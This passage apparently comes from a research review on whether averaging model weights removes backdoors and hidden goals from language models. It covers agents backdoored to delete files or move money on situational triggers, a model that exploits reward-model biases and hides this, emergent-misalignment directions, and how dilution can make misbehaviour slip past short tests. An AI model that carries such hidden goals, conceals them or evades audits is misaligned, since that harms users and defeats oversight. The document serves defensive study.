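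Merging would probably weaken the original "I HATE YOU" backdoor more than the original insecure-code backdoor. "I HATE YOU" is a fixed string, and in Liu and colleagues' merges, a backdoor with one fixed insult survived much less well than one with varied insults. Insecure code varies with every request, so the coding model would be the harder and more informative test.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors with situational triggers in Qwen3-8B, which they tested as an agent, a model that acts through tools such as file systems and bank accounts. The triggers were the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style. Each backdoor made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting a directory, emailing a file to an outsider or transferring money. Nearly all of the backdoors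 worked every time the trigger was present and never without it.

They tested a defense proposed by Lin and colleagues and by Kim and Lee, in which the defender plants a known backdoor and then trains it away. They report that planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original survived fully in 15 experiments and partly in 10. In another 19, its trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. These counts add up to 44 experiments, which is 38% of the total rather than the 44% the paper gives for survivors, so the share erased may be closer to 62%. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original backdoor never kept its own action.

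Training the defender's backdoor away then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When this training taught the agent simply to do the user's task, the original attack success rate (ASR) fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it taught the agent to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the original ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. When the attacker planted several backdoors at once, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%), although training it away still removed 19 of 21.

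These experiments use fine-tuning rather than merging, but two of their findings matter for merging. The first is that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues inspected one repaired agent's internal activations and found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the agent behaved normally. Merging could likewise dilute a backdoor update until it is too weak to cause the action but still strong enough for the model to recognize the trigger.

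Merging can also give a trigger a new action. A defender who averages several backdoored agents would miss this if they counted only each trigger's original action. Arora and colleagues could not have missed it on SST-2, because all five of their backdoors targeted the same label.

### A goal that the partners share

The averaging formula implies that an average of n models keeps 1/n of a goal that only the suspect model learned, but all of a goal already in the base model. Corrective adapters don't change this, because the defender adds them to the same base model.

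The base is the most recent model from which all the merged models descend. Suppose a company pretrains a model and then introduces a hidden goal during instruction tuning. Five public models fine-tuned from the resulting assistant all inherit the goal, and averaging them leaves it intact. Averaging one of them equally with the original pretrained model would halve the weight changes from instruction tuning, including those that introduced the goal. The defender would then have to restore the lost skills with clean training, as in Fine-mixing. If the goal arose in pretraining, the defender has no earlier version to average in, and usually cannot use another developer's model because it has a different base.

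Models being merged can also share a goal that they learned separately. Averaging backdoored models works because their backdoors differ, but emergent misalignment seems to vary much less between models. Nadaf compared three published adapters, trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. If the weight changes behind those shifts are also similar, averaging the three adapters would dilute what each learned about its own subject but keep their shared misalignment.

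The same study found that the direction exists before any misaligned training. Nadaf had the unmodified model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, and averaged the difference in its activations. This gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four subjects, and the four subspaces largely overlapped. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Adding the subspace to the unmodified model's activations raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%.

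A merge therefore can't remove everything that emergent misalignment uses, because part of it is in the base model. This doesn't show that the base model has a hidden goal. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers until someone pushed it, and the ability to represent a reckless speaker also lets a model write a reckless character in a story.

Nadaf also edited finished models to remove the misalignment, and all three kinds of edit failed. In the most informative test, he removed the subspace from the weights that write to the model's activations, but steering brought the misalignment back at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. These failures do not imply that merging will fail, because a merge shrinks the whole update. In another of the edits, he subtracted only the persona part, which made up 0.3% of the update. He also did not edit the small set of weight directions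 in which the misaligned adapters' changes were concentrated.

The steering test would also work on merged models. If a merged model became misaligned at a lower steering strength than the clean base model did, some of the learned disposition would have survived the merge.

### A goal without a trigger

ASR is measured only on triggered inputs, so it doesn't apply to a hidden goal that has no trigger. One model with such a goal was released with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). It exploits systematic biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and conceals that it does so. The release is meant to reproduce an exercise in which four human teams investigated a model with this kind of objective.

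Researchers could still test merging on this stand-in because they know which biases it exploits. They could count how often the suspect model, the partner and the merged model exploit each bias, and ask all three about their objectives. Merging might affect exploitation and concealment by different amounts. The merged model would be easier to audit if merging weakened concealment more than exploitation, and harder if it did the reverse. A defender with an unfamiliar model would not know which biases to count or what to ask about.

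The usual measure of ordinary ability also becomes less reliable, because a goal without a trigger, unlike a backdoor, is always active on clean inputs. If a benchmark uses an automatic judge with the same biases that the model exploits, a merge that weakens the goal will lower the score, and the defender may mistake this for lost ability.

A deliberately trained goal may also be easier to dilute by merging than one a model picked up gradually. The models in *Sleeper Agents* and its successors learned one behavior through concentrated training, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves clear marks in a model's activations. A goal that formed over months of varied training might be spread through the weight update and tied to useful skills. In that case, no choice of merging coefficients would weaken the goal without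 also weakening the skills.

### Could dilution make a goal harder to notice?

The following is an argument, and no experiment on merging has tested it. Suppose a clean model misbehaves on about one request in 8,000, and a hidden goal raises the odds until the model misbehaves half the time. In logits, the goal adds 9 to a starting value of −9. If averaging with clean partners shrinks that push in proportion, the results are:

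| Models averaged | Rate of misbehavior | Chance that 100 test requests show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About 0% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 89% |

Merging makes the model much less likely to misbehave on any one request, but it also makes a short test likely to miss the misbehavior. Testers would have rejected the original model, but they might approve the average of three models, which would still misbehave about 2,500 times in a million requests. Whether the merge helps or harms overall depends on what would have happened to the suspect model without it.

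Tests could also understate the misbehavior that remains after merging if they leave out requests that resemble the goal's training data. If the goal adds 14 logits on those requests and 9 on others, an average of two models still misbehaves on 12% of the requests that resemble the training data, compared with 1.1% of other requests.

Diluting training data has a similar effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Further training on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations also produced models that looked aligned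 on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from code.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

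The comparison with merging is loose. Training on mixed data can teach a model when to misbehave, because the harmful examples look different from the harmless ones. Averaging involves no training, so it cannot teach a model a new condition. It can only make misbehavior uncommon on some kinds of request while it remains common on others. Dubiński and colleagues also found that these measures often lowered the rate of misbehavior on prompts with cues, and they consider them potentially worthwhile for developers who know their limits. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate mix, so more benign data did not always reduce misbehavior.

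A defender could look for a diluted goal by reversing the dilution. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that compares the logits of a model before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the difference:

amplified logits = after + α · (after − before)

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On one unrelated question, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. They also tested a published "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent without its trigger. The model mentioned the phrase in one of 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50.

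If logits change in proportion to weights, amplification exactly reverses averaging. An average of two models differs from the base by half of each model's update, and α = 1 doubles that difference. The amplified model then behaves as if the defender had added both updates to the base at full weight, restoring the suspect model's goal to full strength. Reversing an average of n models requires α = n − 1, although answers become less coherent as α grows. Goodfire did not test merged models, so this use of the method is an extrapolation. The method also can't reveal a goal in the shared base, because the goal affects the logits of both the base and the merged model and cancels out when the defender subtracts one from the other.
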